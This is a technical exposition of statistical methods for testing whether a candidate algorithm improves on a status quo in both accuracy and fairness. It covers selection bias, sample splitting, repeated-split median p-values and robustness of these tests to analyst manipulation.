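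Correlation between the candidates' gains reduces both the bias and the false-rejection rate. The gains are correlated partly because the analyst compares every candidate with the same status quo algorithm on the same people. If the algorithms are equally accurate and make their errors independently, this alone gives the gains of any two candidates a correlation of 0.5. Trained models also tend to make the same errors. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

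The next table shows the effect for 20 candidates when every pair has the same correlation and one requirement is at its boundary.

| Correlation between candidates | False-rejection rate | Average bias in standard errors | Average bias for a group of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.87 | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 34% | 1.32 | 1.9 points |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.59 | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the test wrongly rejects almost three times as often as it should. The rate can rise above the 64% found under independence when candidates rarely look good by chance in the same samples.

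### Bonferroni over a fixed list

The simplest correction requires the analyst to write down all $k$ candidates before seeing the data. The analyst then tests each one on the whole sample and accepts it only if its overall p-value is below $\alpha/k$. The probability of at least one false rejection can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $k\times\alpha/k=\alpha$. This holds however the candidates are correlated. The divisor is the number of candidates, 20, rather than the number of component tests, 60, because each candidate has to pass all three of its tests.

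With 20 candidates, each is tested at the 0.25% level, so every component z-value has to exceed 2.81 instead of 1.645. In the earlier worked example, where unfairness fell by two points, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement required about 3,630 people per group. With 20 candidates, it requires about 7,810.

After that, the required sample size rises slowly. Testing a list of 1,000 candidates takes about 3.6 times as many people as testing a single candidate, and testing a list of a million takes about 6.2 times as many. These figures assume that the normal approximation is accurate far into the tails. The bootstrap that Auerbach and colleagues use would also need an enormous number of resamples to estimate such small p-values.

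Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when candidates resemble one another. Mania and colleagues started from the same inequality and calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images were enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models, all to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. Taking the models' similarity into account raised that number about fourfold. But the calculation assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the models.

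### Inference on winners

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winner's estimate using its distribution given that it won. Before selection, the estimate follows a normal distribution around the true value. If the estimates are independent, selection removes the part of this distribution below the runner-up's estimate. The method finds the true value that would make the observed estimate typical of the truncated distribution.

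For candidates with equal standard errors, the corrected one-sided p-value at zero margin has a simple form. If $z_1$ is the winner's z-value and $z_2$ the runner-up's,

$$p=\frac{1-\Phi(z_1)}{1-\Phi(z_2)}$$

Suppose the winner has a z-value of 2.0, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.023. If the runner-up's z-value is 1.6, the corrected p-value is 0.42, and the estimated gain falls from 2.8 points to 0.8, using the standard error of 1.41 points from the group of 500. If the runner-up's z-value is instead zero, the corrected p-value is 0.046 and the estimate barely changes.

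A 95% interval built this way covers the winner's true value at least 95% of the time among the samples in which that particular candidate wins. However, the interval is very wide when the winner's estimate is close to the runner-up's.

A simpler alternative, called projection, widens the intervals until there is a 95% probability that they all contain their candidates' true values. With 20 independent candidates, each interval is 54% wider than usual, even if the winner is obvious. The guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible winners, not for each one separately.

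Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid as the default. It first calculates a very wide projection interval, with 99.5% coverage, and then applies the truncation method, assuming the true value lies inside that interval. The result is never wider than the first interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid guarantees coverage only on average. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes another kind of interval, which covers all candidates simultaneously but is most precise for the winner and its close rivals.

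The effect of selection varies between applications. One example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, and the other 12 had no significant effect. When the Department of Labor tried the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, average earnings were $1,135 lower than in the control group.

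Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme's effects really had differed between the two studies, and that the winner's curse explained little of the gap. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the truncation and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The winner's curse had been a plausible explanation because, in simulations calibrated to the JOBSTART data, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000, and 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

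In the other application, they selected neighbourhoods where children from poor families earn more as adults, and many candidates were close together. The ordinary estimate of the average benefit was 12.25 percentile points of adult income, with an interval 1.13 points wide. The hybrid method gave 10.27 with an interval 3.58 points wide, and truncation alone gave 8.19 with an interval 21.46 points wide.

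The methods need a finite set of candidates, a known selection rule and a good estimate of how all the candidates' results vary together. The working-paper version by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) lets the analyst select on one measure and draw conclusions about another, which would help when a candidate is chosen for fairness and judged on accuracy. For an improvability test, the method would still have to be extended to three requirements, one of which involves an absolute value.

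### The reusable holdout

Both corrections above work poorly when an analyst uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels for 20,000 cases, then divided the cases equally between a training sample and a holdout, the sample kept back for checking. They selected attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both samples and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training sample into one classifier.

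This classifier scored over 63% on both samples, although no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. Checking single attributes against the holdout was enough to make the holdout unreliable, because 500 small chance correlations added up. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped, since both reuse the data that guided the selection.

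Their remedy still sets a holdout aside, but allows the analyst to return to it many times through an intermediary program called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training sample freely. To check an average, such as the share of correct decisions, the analyst submits it to the program, which proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the average in both samples and compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
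2. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average plus further noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. An analyst who learns so little about individual cases in the holdout cannot tailor a candidate to their peculiarities. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true average, as long as the number of training averages off by more than $\tau/2$ stays below the budget $B$. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout if $B$ grows more slowly than the square of that size.

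The cost is the amount of data the proof requires. For $m$ queries, one version of the bound works out at

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

For 20 queries, a budget of one, 95% confidence and a precision of two percentage points, this is about 28 million people. For 20 averages fixed in advance, a standard inequality gives the same precision with about 8,400. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theoretical settings for direct use, and with looser ones a holdout of 10,000 was enough to prevent overfitting in their experiment. But the reported accuracy could then be off by up to four points, too imprecise to detect the two-point fall in unfairness from the worked example. The program also returns estimates rather than p-values, so an analyst would have to build the test of the three requirements from those estimates.

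### Why an open-ended search is harder

Developers can rarely list all the candidates in a machine-learning search in advance. Training is itself a search, since it adjusts a model's parameters to fit the data, and another sample would have produced a different model. If a developer trains and tests 20 models on the same people, dividing α by 20 does not account for the search during training.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, study a common form of search in which a firm retrains a model repeatedly with random variations, measures each version's disparity on data left out of its training, and deploys the version with the lowest measured disparity. They distinguish that version's true disparity from its measured disparity, because the firm sees only the measured one. If the firm fixes the number of retrainings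 in advance, a Bonferroni correction can still work, because each version is tested on people left out of its training data. The correction fails once the firm uses the test results to change the inputs or the training method.

The number of possible candidates then becomes enormous, because each test result could lead the developer to try something different next. On a test sample of $n$ people, the share of correct decisions can take $n+1$ values, so Mania and colleagues count up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible candidates after $k$ rounds. With 1,000 people and 20 rounds, that is about $10^{57}$, and a Bonferroni correction would have to cover all of them. In the worst case, the error in a measured accuracy is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. For 100 candidates and 1,000 people, ignoring constants, that is 32 percentage points instead of seven.

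Inference on winners requires the analyst to know which other samples would have led to the same winner, because the distribution can't be truncated correctly otherwise. The analyst can easily work this out when the rule is to take the largest of 13 estimates, but nobody can when a developer trains a neural network, inspects the errors, drops a variable and trains again. The reusable holdout allows this kind of improvisation, but few hospitals or lenders have samples large enough for its formal guarantee. Auerbach and colleagues instead split the sample and keep the test part out of the search, so the developer can search the training part in almost any way.

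## Theory of the test with one sample split

The single-split test of Auerbach and colleagues uses one part of the dataset to find a candidate and the other part to run the intersection-union test on it. An analyst who has already fixed the measures, margins and level proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the $n$ people at random into a training sample of $m$ and a test sample of $\ell$.
2. Apply the selection rule to the training sample to obtain the candidate $a_1$.
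3. Run $a_0$ and $a_1$ on the test sample and compute a statistic for each of the three requirements.
4. Resample the test sample to find a critical value for each statistic.
5. Reject the union null if all three statistics exceed their critical values.

### The statistics and the bootstrap

The analyst estimates each performance measure by replacing population averages with sums over the people in the test sample who belong to group $g$:

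$$\hat U^g(a)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,G_i=g}u(X_i,Y_i,a(X_i))}{\sum_{i:\,G_i=g}w(X_i,Y_i,a(X_i))}$$

With $\hat D(a)=|\hat U_F^r(a)-\hat U_F^b(a)|$ for the estimated unfairness, the three statistics are

$$\hat T_r=\hat U_A^r(a_1)-(1+\Delta_r)\,\hat U_A^r(a_0)$$

$$\hat T_b=\hat U_A^b(a_1)-(1+\Delta_b)\,\hat U_A^b(a_0)$$

$$\hat T_f=(1-\Delta_f)\,\hat D(a_0)-\hat D(a_1)$$

With these signs, positive values favour the candidate, and each component hypothesis is that the true value is zero or less. In the earlier example, with 1,000 people per group and zero margins, the statistics are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02.

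The bootstrap estimates how far each statistic could stray from its true value by chance. A computer draws $\ell$ people from the test sample with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the statistics. It does this $B$ times. If $T_j^*$ is a recalculated value of $\hat T_j$, the critical value $\hat c_j$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $\sqrt{\ell}\,(T_j^*-\hat T_j)$. The test rejects $H_j$ if $\sqrt{\ell}\,\hat T_j>\hat c_j$. The corresponding p-value is the share of draws with a deviation at least as large as the statistic:

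$$\hat p_j=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\left\{\sqrt{\ell}\,(T_{j,k}^*-\hat T_j)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\ell}\,\hat T_j\right\}$$

Subtracting $\hat T_j$ from the resampled values, called recentring, is necessary because those values cluster around the observed statistic, whereas under the null hypothesis the true value is zero or below. In the worked example, the resampled fairness statistics would cluster around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0153, and 95% of their deviations from 0.02 would be below 0.025, the same cut-off as under the normal approximation. Without recentring, the critical value would be about 0.045, and the observed statistic could hardly ever exceed it.

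Each draw takes a person's whole record, which keeps the two algorithms' results for that person paired. The candidate stays the same in every draw because the aim is to test whether this candidate is an improvement. Retraining it would add the variation between the candidates that other datasets would have produced.

Two formulas in the January 2025 version of the paper need correcting. Near the end of the test's description, the fairness margin is printed as $(1+\Delta_f)$ but should be $(1-\Delta_f)$ throughout. If the status quo gap is ten points and $\Delta_f=0.2$, a candidate's gap has to be below eight points, but under the misprinted formula it could be almost twelve. The p-value formulas also omit the factor $\sqrt{\ell}$ in front of $\hat T_j$ while keeping it in front of the deviations. With 2,000 people in the test sample, this factor is about 45. In the worked example, leaving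 it out would put all three p-values between 0.45 and 0.49, and the test would almost never reject.

### Why the split restores validity

The people in the test sample had no influence on the choice of candidate. Given the training sample, $a_1$ is therefore a fixed algorithm, exactly as if the analyst had written it down before collecting the test data, and the proof for a single candidate applies. Writing $S$ for the training sample, and assuming that every candidate the search could return fails at least one requirement,

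$$P(\text{reject})=E\big[P(\text{reject}\mid S)\big]\le\alpha$$

because the probability inside the brackets is at most α for each $S$, at least approximately in a large test sample.

The test needs no correction for the number of models the developer tried, because even after searching over a million models, the developer evaluates only one on the test sample. The winner's curse inflates the candidate's results on the training sample but not on the test sample, which the developer did not use to choose it.

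The protection from splitting the sample covers only one use of the test sample. If a developer learns that the candidate failed, builds another and tests it on the same people, the choice of algorithm now depends on the test sample too. The same problem can arise before the split, for instance if somebody chooses the input variables by their correlation with the outcome in the full dataset.

### From one candidate to the whole class

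The hypothesis in dispute is usually that *no* permitted algorithm improves on the status quo, but the test covers only one, $a_1$. If no permitted algorithm is an improvement, then $a_1$ is not, so the broad hypothesis implies the union null for $a_1$. Evidence against the union null is therefore evidence against the broad hypothesis, even if $a_1$ is far from the best permitted algorithm.

Failing to reject for $a_1$ does not show that the class contains no better algorithm, because the test examines only $a_1$. The candidate also has to belong to the class. If a hospital has only 40 places, a candidate that selects 50 patients may find more of those in need, but that does not show that there is a better way to fill 40 places.

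The guarantee also holds when a better algorithm exists but the search returns a different one that fails. Conditioning on the training sample again shows that the probability that $a_1$ fails *and* the test rejects is at most about α. This matters to an organisation that intends to deploy $a_1$, since it needs to know whether that particular algorithm is better.

### The kink at zero unfairness

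It is straightforward to prove that the bootstrap works for the two accuracy statistics, because they depend smoothly on averages. The proof is harder for unfairness, which is an absolute value, because $|x|$ has a kink at zero.

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, use the absolute value of a mean as their simplest example of the difficulty. If the true mean is zero, the estimated absolute value can only be too high. But when the sample mean lies one standard error from zero, about 48% of the resampled absolute values fall below the estimate, so the bootstrap distribution wrongly includes errors in both directions. More data do not help, because the sample mean still typically lies about one standard error from zero. Fang and Santos proved that when the underlying estimates are approximately normal, the standard bootstrap is consistent if and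 only if the function is fully differentiable at the true value. The absolute value is differentiable everywhere except at zero.

The improvability test escapes the problem because the status quo is unfair to begin with. Let $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ be the true differences between the groups under the status quo and the candidate, with their signs. The fairness hypothesis $H_f$ is true when

$$|\delta_1|\ \ge\ (1-\Delta_f)\,|\delta_0|$$

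If $|\delta_0|>0$ and $\Delta_f<1$, the right-hand side is positive, so neither difference can be zero. For example, with a status quo gap of ten points and $\Delta_f=0.2$, $H_f$ is true only if the candidate's gap is at least eight points. The bootstrap therefore works wherever $H_f$ is true.

A candidate with no gap is at the kink, but then $H_f$ is false. If the union null is still true, accuracy must have failed to rise enough in one of the groups, and the test of that requirement involves no absolute value. The three-line proof for an intersection-union test requires only one true component hypothesis with a valid test, so a faulty fairness test does not invalidate the overall test in this case. The bootstrap is also conservative at the kink. It allows for errors in both directions, so in large samples its critical value is at or above the correct one, which reduces power somewhat.

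The argument fails if the status quo has no true unfairness. Suppose unfairness is measured by the gap in selection rates between two groups, and a candidate uses quotas to equalize those rates, so its gap is exactly zero in every sample. If the status quo's true gap is also zero, the candidate cannot be fairer. But the status quo's measured gap will differ from zero by chance, and the fairness test rejects whenever it is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero in either direction. This happens 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Requiring the status quo's true unfairness to be positive excludes this case.

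### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Theorem 1 of Auerbach and colleagues states that if no algorithm in the class improves on the status quo, and the theorem's assumptions hold, then

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}P(\text{reject})\le\alpha$$

As the dataset grows, the false-rejection rate eventually drops to α or stays only negligibly above it. This holds when the observations are independent, the outcomes are bounded, and the candidate is not nearly identical to the status quo.

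Records may not be independent if the same patients recur, as can happen in several years of hospital data. If every person in the test sample appeared twice with identical entries, the bootstrap would treat 1,000 people as 2,000 and underestimate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. A component test at the 5% level would then have a false-rejection rate of about 12%. A random split of such records would also put some patients in both samples, so the algorithm would be tested on some of the same people used to choose it. The analyst can avoid both problems by splitting and resampling patients instead of records.

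The other two assumptions are needed because the candidate can change as the training sample grows. The normal approximation therefore has to work for a whole sequence of candidates. For an average over $\ell$ people, the Berry–Esseen inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the error of that approximation to

$$\frac{M}{2\sigma\sqrt{\ell}}$$

where $M$ is the furthest that one person's contribution can be from the average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the contributions. Bounded outcomes put a ceiling on $M$. Excluding candidates that are nearly identical to the status quo keeps $\sigma$ away from zero. In group $r$ of the worked example, the limit is about five percentage points, and the actual error is much smaller.

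The approximation can be very poor when two algorithms differ on few people. Suppose a lender's new scoring rule changes many decisions in group $b$ but hardly any in group $r$. Within group $r$ it earns $100 more than the old rule on 1% of applicants and loses $2,000 on another 0.05%, so average profit does not change. A test sample with 1,000 people from this group has a 61% chance of containing none of the costly applicants. The sample then contains about ten small gains and no losses. Resampling cannot add the missing losses, so the test nearly always rejects. If the other two requirements are clearly met, the whole test falsely rejects about 59% of the time. With 100,000 people from the group, the sample would contain about 50 of the costly applicants, and the rate would be much closer to 5%.

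However, if the candidate becomes increasingly similar to the status quo as the training sample grows, no sample size is guaranteed to be large enough. This could easily happen when the search finds little to improve. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) addresses the same problem for split-sample estimators in general. It compares its test with an ideal one that switches to a different p-value when the variance vanishes and the estimated quantity stays within ordinary sampling error of the hypothesised value.

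If the search returns the status quo algorithm itself and the margins are zero, every statistic and every resampled value is zero. The p-value is then 1 if the analyst counts ties against the candidate, as the formula above does. With a strict inequality, the p-value is 0, and the test would reject the null hypothesis of no improvement even though the two algorithms are identical.

Theorem 1 also holds for one fixed distribution at a time. For any given population that satisfies the assumptions, some sample size is large enough, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. In the quota example, suppose now that the quotas are slightly unequal, so that the candidate's known gap is positive and equal to the status quo's true gap. The fairness test's false-rejection rate is 6.6% if this gap is a quarter of the standard error of the status quo's measured gap, and 5.0% if it is one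 standard error. Collecting more data eventually makes any particular gap many standard errors wide, but at every sample size there are smaller gaps for which the rate is still close to 10%.

Fang and Santos repeat an earlier warning that pointwise approximations of this kind may be unreliable. An analyst can check how close a dataset comes to the cases where they may fail. In the worked example, the status quo's gap is eight points, or 3.8 standard errors, so the kink is not a concern. The analyst can just as easily count the people on whom the algorithms differ and check how much the result depends on a few of them.

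### The cost in power

With one split, the algorithm is chosen without the test sample and tested without the training sample, so each step uses less information. Chakraborty, Lee and Katsevich (2026), in *Power of masking methods for adaptive testing in a multivariate normal means problem*, compared a split-sample method with an idealised benchmark that uses all the data for both learning and testing and still has valid p-values. The split-sample method was less powerful even with the best possible split, because it lost power at both stages.

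Testing on only a fraction κ of the data multiplies a true effect, measured in standard errors, by $\sqrt\kappa$. This factor appears in the power formula of *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) and in the example of a single normal mean in *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023). An effect of three standard errors in the full sample becomes 2.1 in half of it, and the power of a one-sided test at 5% falls from 91% to 68%.

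Using part of the data to choose which direction to test does not always make up for the smaller sample left for the test. *Simple sufficient condition for inadmissibility of Moran's single-split test* (Jacobovic, 2021) describes Moran's 1973 proposal to use the first part of the data to estimate the direction in which a parameter departs from the null hypothesis, then test only that direction on the second part. For a single normal mean, the ordinary two-sided test on the whole sample is at least as powerful as Moran's test for every true value of the mean. Jacobovic proved that Moran's test is also inadmissible for normal data in several dimensions, meaning that some other test of the same level is never less powerful and sometimes more so.

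These results apply to problems simple enough to have a good test on the whole sample. In 1975, David Cox studied a problem closer to a search, in which only one of several populations has a positive mean. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) reproduces his calculations. The analyst uses the first part of the data to pick the population with the highest average and the second part to test it. With ten populations, a true mean four standard errors above zero and a test at the 1% level, the chance of picking the right population and confirming it was 54% when the first part took 20% of the data, 64% when it took 40%, and 53% when it took 60%. A test designed for this problem, which used all the data and corrected for the choice, succeeded 82% of the time. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which is a modest loss in return for being able to search freely.

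### Choosing the fraction

Cox's reasoning also applies to the earlier worked example. Suppose the dataset contains 7,260 people per group and the developer has 20 candidates, all of which clearly raise accuracy in both groups. One reduces unfairness by two points and the other 19 leave it unchanged. The developer chooses the candidate with the largest measured reduction in the training sample. If the 20 measurements are independent, the chances are as follows.

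| Share of data used for training | Search picks the right candidate | Test then confirms it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 93% | 38% |
| 40% | 63% | 86% | 55% |
| 50% | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| 60% | 78% | 72% | 56% |
| 80% | 87% | 47% | 41% |

An even split is the best of these, but anything from 40% to 60% is almost as good. A Bonferroni correction over the same 20 candidates, using the whole sample, would detect the improvement 76% of the time. The split is therefore wasteful if the developer can list the candidates in advance, but useful when the search itself produces them.

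When the developer trains an algorithm, the best fraction depends on how quickly the results improve with more data. In the model that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed, the unknown features of the problem affect the best split only through this learning curve. A simple invented curve gives a sense of the range. Let training on $m$ people achieve a fraction $1-k/m$ of the largest possible improvement, and let the standard error depend only on the size of the test sample. The training sample that maximises the power of a single component test is then

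$$m=\frac{\sqrt{k^2+8kn}-k}{2}$$

With $k=100$, the best training sample is 400 people out of 1,000, but only about 1,365 out of 10,000. If learning is ten times slower, so that $k=1{,}000$, the best training sample out of 10,000 rises to 4,000. Once the candidate has stopped improving much, there is no need to use a large share of a large dataset for training.

Research on other split-sample tests gives no universal fraction either. *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021) found that, for confidence sets based on a split likelihood ratio, the best split approaches one half as the number of dimensions grows. For hypothesis tests based on the same ratio, Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio for the split likelihood ratio test*, found that the best fraction depends on how many parameters the hypothesis fixes. When it fixes many, less than half of the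 data should go to the test. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) showed that, in a linear model, the two parts must be of comparable size to detect the weakest signals, but the exact ratio that maximises power depends on unknown parameters there too.

*Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) gives a very different rule for splitting the sample. With 2,000 observations it assigns half to training, but with 100,000 it assigns 98,336 and leaves only 1,664 for the test. Its procedure tests a hypothesis about the best possible predictor, so a badly trained model can cause false rejections, and keeping the test sample relatively small controls them. The improvability test does not need this control, because its hypothesis concerns the candidate actually found. A poor candidate makes a rejection less likely but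 does not make it invalid. Following the rule could even leave too few people for the test, since confirming the two-point fall in unfairness with 80% power takes about 3,630 test people per group, however good the training was.

Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, choose the split fraction by simulation. They take real records, add effects of known size to randomly chosen outcomes, and run the whole procedure with every split from 1% to 99%. Power is typically flat near its maximum, so they accept any fraction that achieves at least 95% of that maximum. Someone auditing an algorithm could do the same with records from an earlier year, if they fix the fraction before looking at the test sample. Trying several fractions and reporting the most favourable result would bring back the selection problem that the split was meant to solve.

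Even when the fraction of people in the test sample is fixed in advance, the people themselves are chosen at random. Cox saw this as the obvious disadvantage of the method, because two investigators can apply the same procedure to the same data and get different answers.

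## Theory of repeated splits and selective reporting

The earlier example with 7,260 people per group, split evenly, shows how much Cox's objection matters. Suppose that, whatever the split, the search returns the candidate that reduces unfairness by two points. The test on a single split then has an 80% chance of rejecting the union null. If two analysts each draw their own split of the same data, there is still a 23% chance that one rejects and the other doesn't.

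The p-values vary even more. If measured unfairness falls by exactly two points on the whole dataset, 90% of random splits give a p-value between 0.0001 and 0.09, and about 12% give one above 0.05. Meinshausen and colleagues named this the "p-value lottery" in 2009.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, found the same instability in published economics. One of their examples uses data on 390 parliamentary candidates in Sierra Leone, with 48 characteristics per candidate. A standard method splits the data at random to decide how many characteristics a regression should keep. It could keep 14 characteristics or none depending only on the split, and each of these outcomes had a probability above 20%. The original researchers had guarded against this by splitting the data 400 times and keeping the characteristics that the method selected in more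 than half of the splits.

### Trying again until a split rejects

An analyst who wants a rejection can draw splits in private and report the best one. If there is no improvement and each test has a 5% chance of rejecting, ten independent tries produce at least one rejection with probability

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Tests on different splits of one dataset are not independent, because their test samples share people. If the candidate is the same every time, the correlation between two z-values equals the share of the data in the test sample, so it is 0.5 for an even split. At that correlation, ten splits produce at least one rejection 25% of the time, compared with 12% at a correlation of 0.9. Different splits usually lead to different candidates, which can lower the correlation and raise the chance that retrying produces a rejection.

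Retrying with new random splits is most likely to produce a significant result when the full sample already favors the new algorithm. Suppose the full sample gives a p-value of 0.16 for the fairness requirement and clearly meets the other two requirements. Each random half then has a 9% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 62%.

### The median p-value rule

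Auerbach and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure $K$ times, with a new split and a new search each time, and rejecting only if the median p-value is below $\alpha/2$, which is 0.025 for a 5% test.

The halved level comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. Let $\phi_k$ equal 1 if split $k$ gives a p-value below $\alpha/2$, and 0 otherwise.

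1. If the median p-value is below $\alpha/2$, at least half of the $\phi_k$ equal 1, so their average $S$ is at least 1/2.
2. If no permitted algorithm is an improvement, each $\phi_k$ equals 1 with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the expected value of $S$ is at most $\alpha/2$.
3. By Markov's inequality, $P(S\ge 1/2)\le 2E[S]\le\alpha$.

The proof allows any dependence between the splits. As with a single split, the level holds approximately in large samples.

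With an odd number of splits, the bound is slightly tighter. Seven splits reject only if at least four p-values are below 0.025, so the false-rejection rate is at most

$$\frac{7\times0.025}{4}\approx 4.4\%$$

*MATCH* (2026), a paper on a different testing problem, uses this exact factor, which is 7/4 for seven splits. With it, the cut-off for the median could be 0.0286 instead of 0.025.

The analyst must take the largest of the three component p-values within each split before taking the median across splits. Suppose that of seven candidates, three fail only on fairness, two only on accuracy for group $r$ and two only on accuracy for group $b$. None is an improvement, and every split correctly gives a large p-value. But each requirement is met by at least four of the seven, so all three component medians would be tiny, and an analyst who took the medians first would wrongly reject the null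 hypothesis.

A rejection does not identify which algorithm to deploy, since each of the seven splits can produce a different candidate. Auerbach and colleagues suggest applying the selection rule to the entire dataset and using the resulting algorithm. That algorithm is trained on more data than any of the seven, but no test sample is left to check it on.

### How conservative the rule is

The false-rejection rate reaches 4.4% only if exactly four of the seven splits reject in 4.4% of datasets and none reject in the rest. If the splits always agreed, the rate would be 2.5%, and if they were independent, it would be 0.0013%.

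Independently drawn splits can't quite produce the worst case. Let $q$ be the share of all possible splits of a dataset that give a p-value below 0.025. The probability that at least four of seven random splits do so is at most $1.25q$. When the null hypothesis is true, $q$ averages at most 0.025, so the false rejection rate is at most about 3.1%. This ceiling rises towards 5% as the number of splits grows. A rate near 5% would require slightly more than half of the possible splits to reject in almost 5% of datasets, and none to reject in the rest. That might happen if the result depended on whether one extreme record landed in the training sample, but this pattern is unusual.

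The next table uses the earlier example with 7,260 people per group and the same candidate in every split. Its last column is a benchmark that averages the z-values from a very large number of splits and uses the exact cut-off for that average.

| True fall in unfairness | One split rejects | Median of seven rejects | Average with exact cut-off rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 0.6% | 5% |
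| 1 point | 34% | 18% | 55% |
| 2 points | 80% | 75% | 97% |
| 3 points | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The median rule loses a lot of power when the improvement is small, but it beats the single split once power exceeds about 92%. Auerbach and colleagues expected a similar pattern, based on DiCiccio and colleagues' 2020 analysis of one-sided tests of a mean. The benchmark does so well here because the candidate is the same in every split, so averaging over splits recovers the whole sample. Averaging would help less in a real search.

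With seven splits, the result also depends a good deal on which splits are drawn. In the two-point case, two analysts who each use the median of seven splits disagree 15% of the time, compared with about 2% if each uses 400 splits.

### The game between policymaker and analyst

Auerbach and colleagues justify repeated splitting mainly as a protection against manipulation. They model it as a game in which no improvement exists but the analyst wants a rejection anyway:

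1. The policymaker requires either one split at level $\alpha$ or the median of $K$ splits at level $\alpha/2$.
2. The analyst decides how many times, $m$, to run the required procedure in secret. Each extra run costs at least as much as the one before.
3. The analyst sees the $m$ results and reports one of them. The policymaker treats it as if it were the only one.
4. The analyst gains 1 if the reported result rejects the null hypothesis and pays the cost of the runs in either case. The policymaker gets 1 if it does not reject.

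A procedure is more robust to manipulation if it gives the policymaker a higher expected payoff, which means a lower probability of false rejection. The paper's verbal restatement of this definition has "higher" where it should have "lower".

Theorem 3 states that the median procedure is more robust than the single split if $K$ is large enough. It assumes that a second try at the single split is worth its cost:

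$$P(\text{second split rejects}\mid\text{first does not})>\frac{c_1(2)-c_1(1)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $c_1(m)$ is the cost of $m$ tries. With a correlation of 0.5 and a level of 5%, this holds if the second try costs less than 3.8% of what a rejection is worth to the analyst.

The proof compares the effect of retrying under each procedure. With one split, the analyst tries at least twice, so the false-rejection rate is above $\alpha$. With the median of many splits, the share of rejections in each run is close to $q$, the share among all possible splits of that dataset. Repeating the run gives the same answer, so the analyst gains little from it. The procedure rejects only if $q$ is about one half or more, which by Markov's inequality happens in at most a proportion $\alpha$ of datasets.

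### How much the result depends on cost

In Theorem 3, the policymaker can choose $K$ after the analyst's costs are known. These costs limit how many runs are worth making, and $K$ must be large enough for that number of runs. If $K$ stays fixed, the chance of at least one false rejection grows with the number of secret runs.

| Secret runs | One split, independent | One split, correlation 0.5 | Median of seven, independent | Median of seven, correlation 0.5 |
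|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.0013% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 0.013% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 56% | 0.13% | 6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 81% | 1.3% | 10% |

In every row, the median of seven is far harder to manipulate than a single split. But at a correlation of 0.5, its false-rejection rate passes 5% after about 70 secret runs, or 490 splits. A computer might finish these in an afternoon if the search is quick. With 1,000 splits in each run, the rate would be only 0.4% after 1,000 runs.

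Auerbach and colleagues also give a specific number of splits for the case where all the p-values are independent. Their Proposition 1 says that the median procedure is then more robust whenever

$$K>-\frac{2\ln\alpha}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

At $\alpha=0.05$ the right-hand side is 6.6, so seven splits are enough, and the paper uses seven for the hospital data. The number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose here. If the p-values are independent, a single run has a false-rejection rate below 5% for any number of splits, even two, so the protection does not begin at seven. The bound also assumes independence, which is unrealistic for splits of one dataset.

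The lemma behind Proposition 1 states that the median procedure's false-rejection rate stays below $\alpha$ for every number of secret runs, but the proof shows this only for one run. With seven independent splits, the rate passes 5% after about 4,000 runs and approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. The proposition's conclusion still holds if a run of the median procedure costs at least as much as a single split, as it normally would, but it does not hold for every pair of cost functions the model allows.

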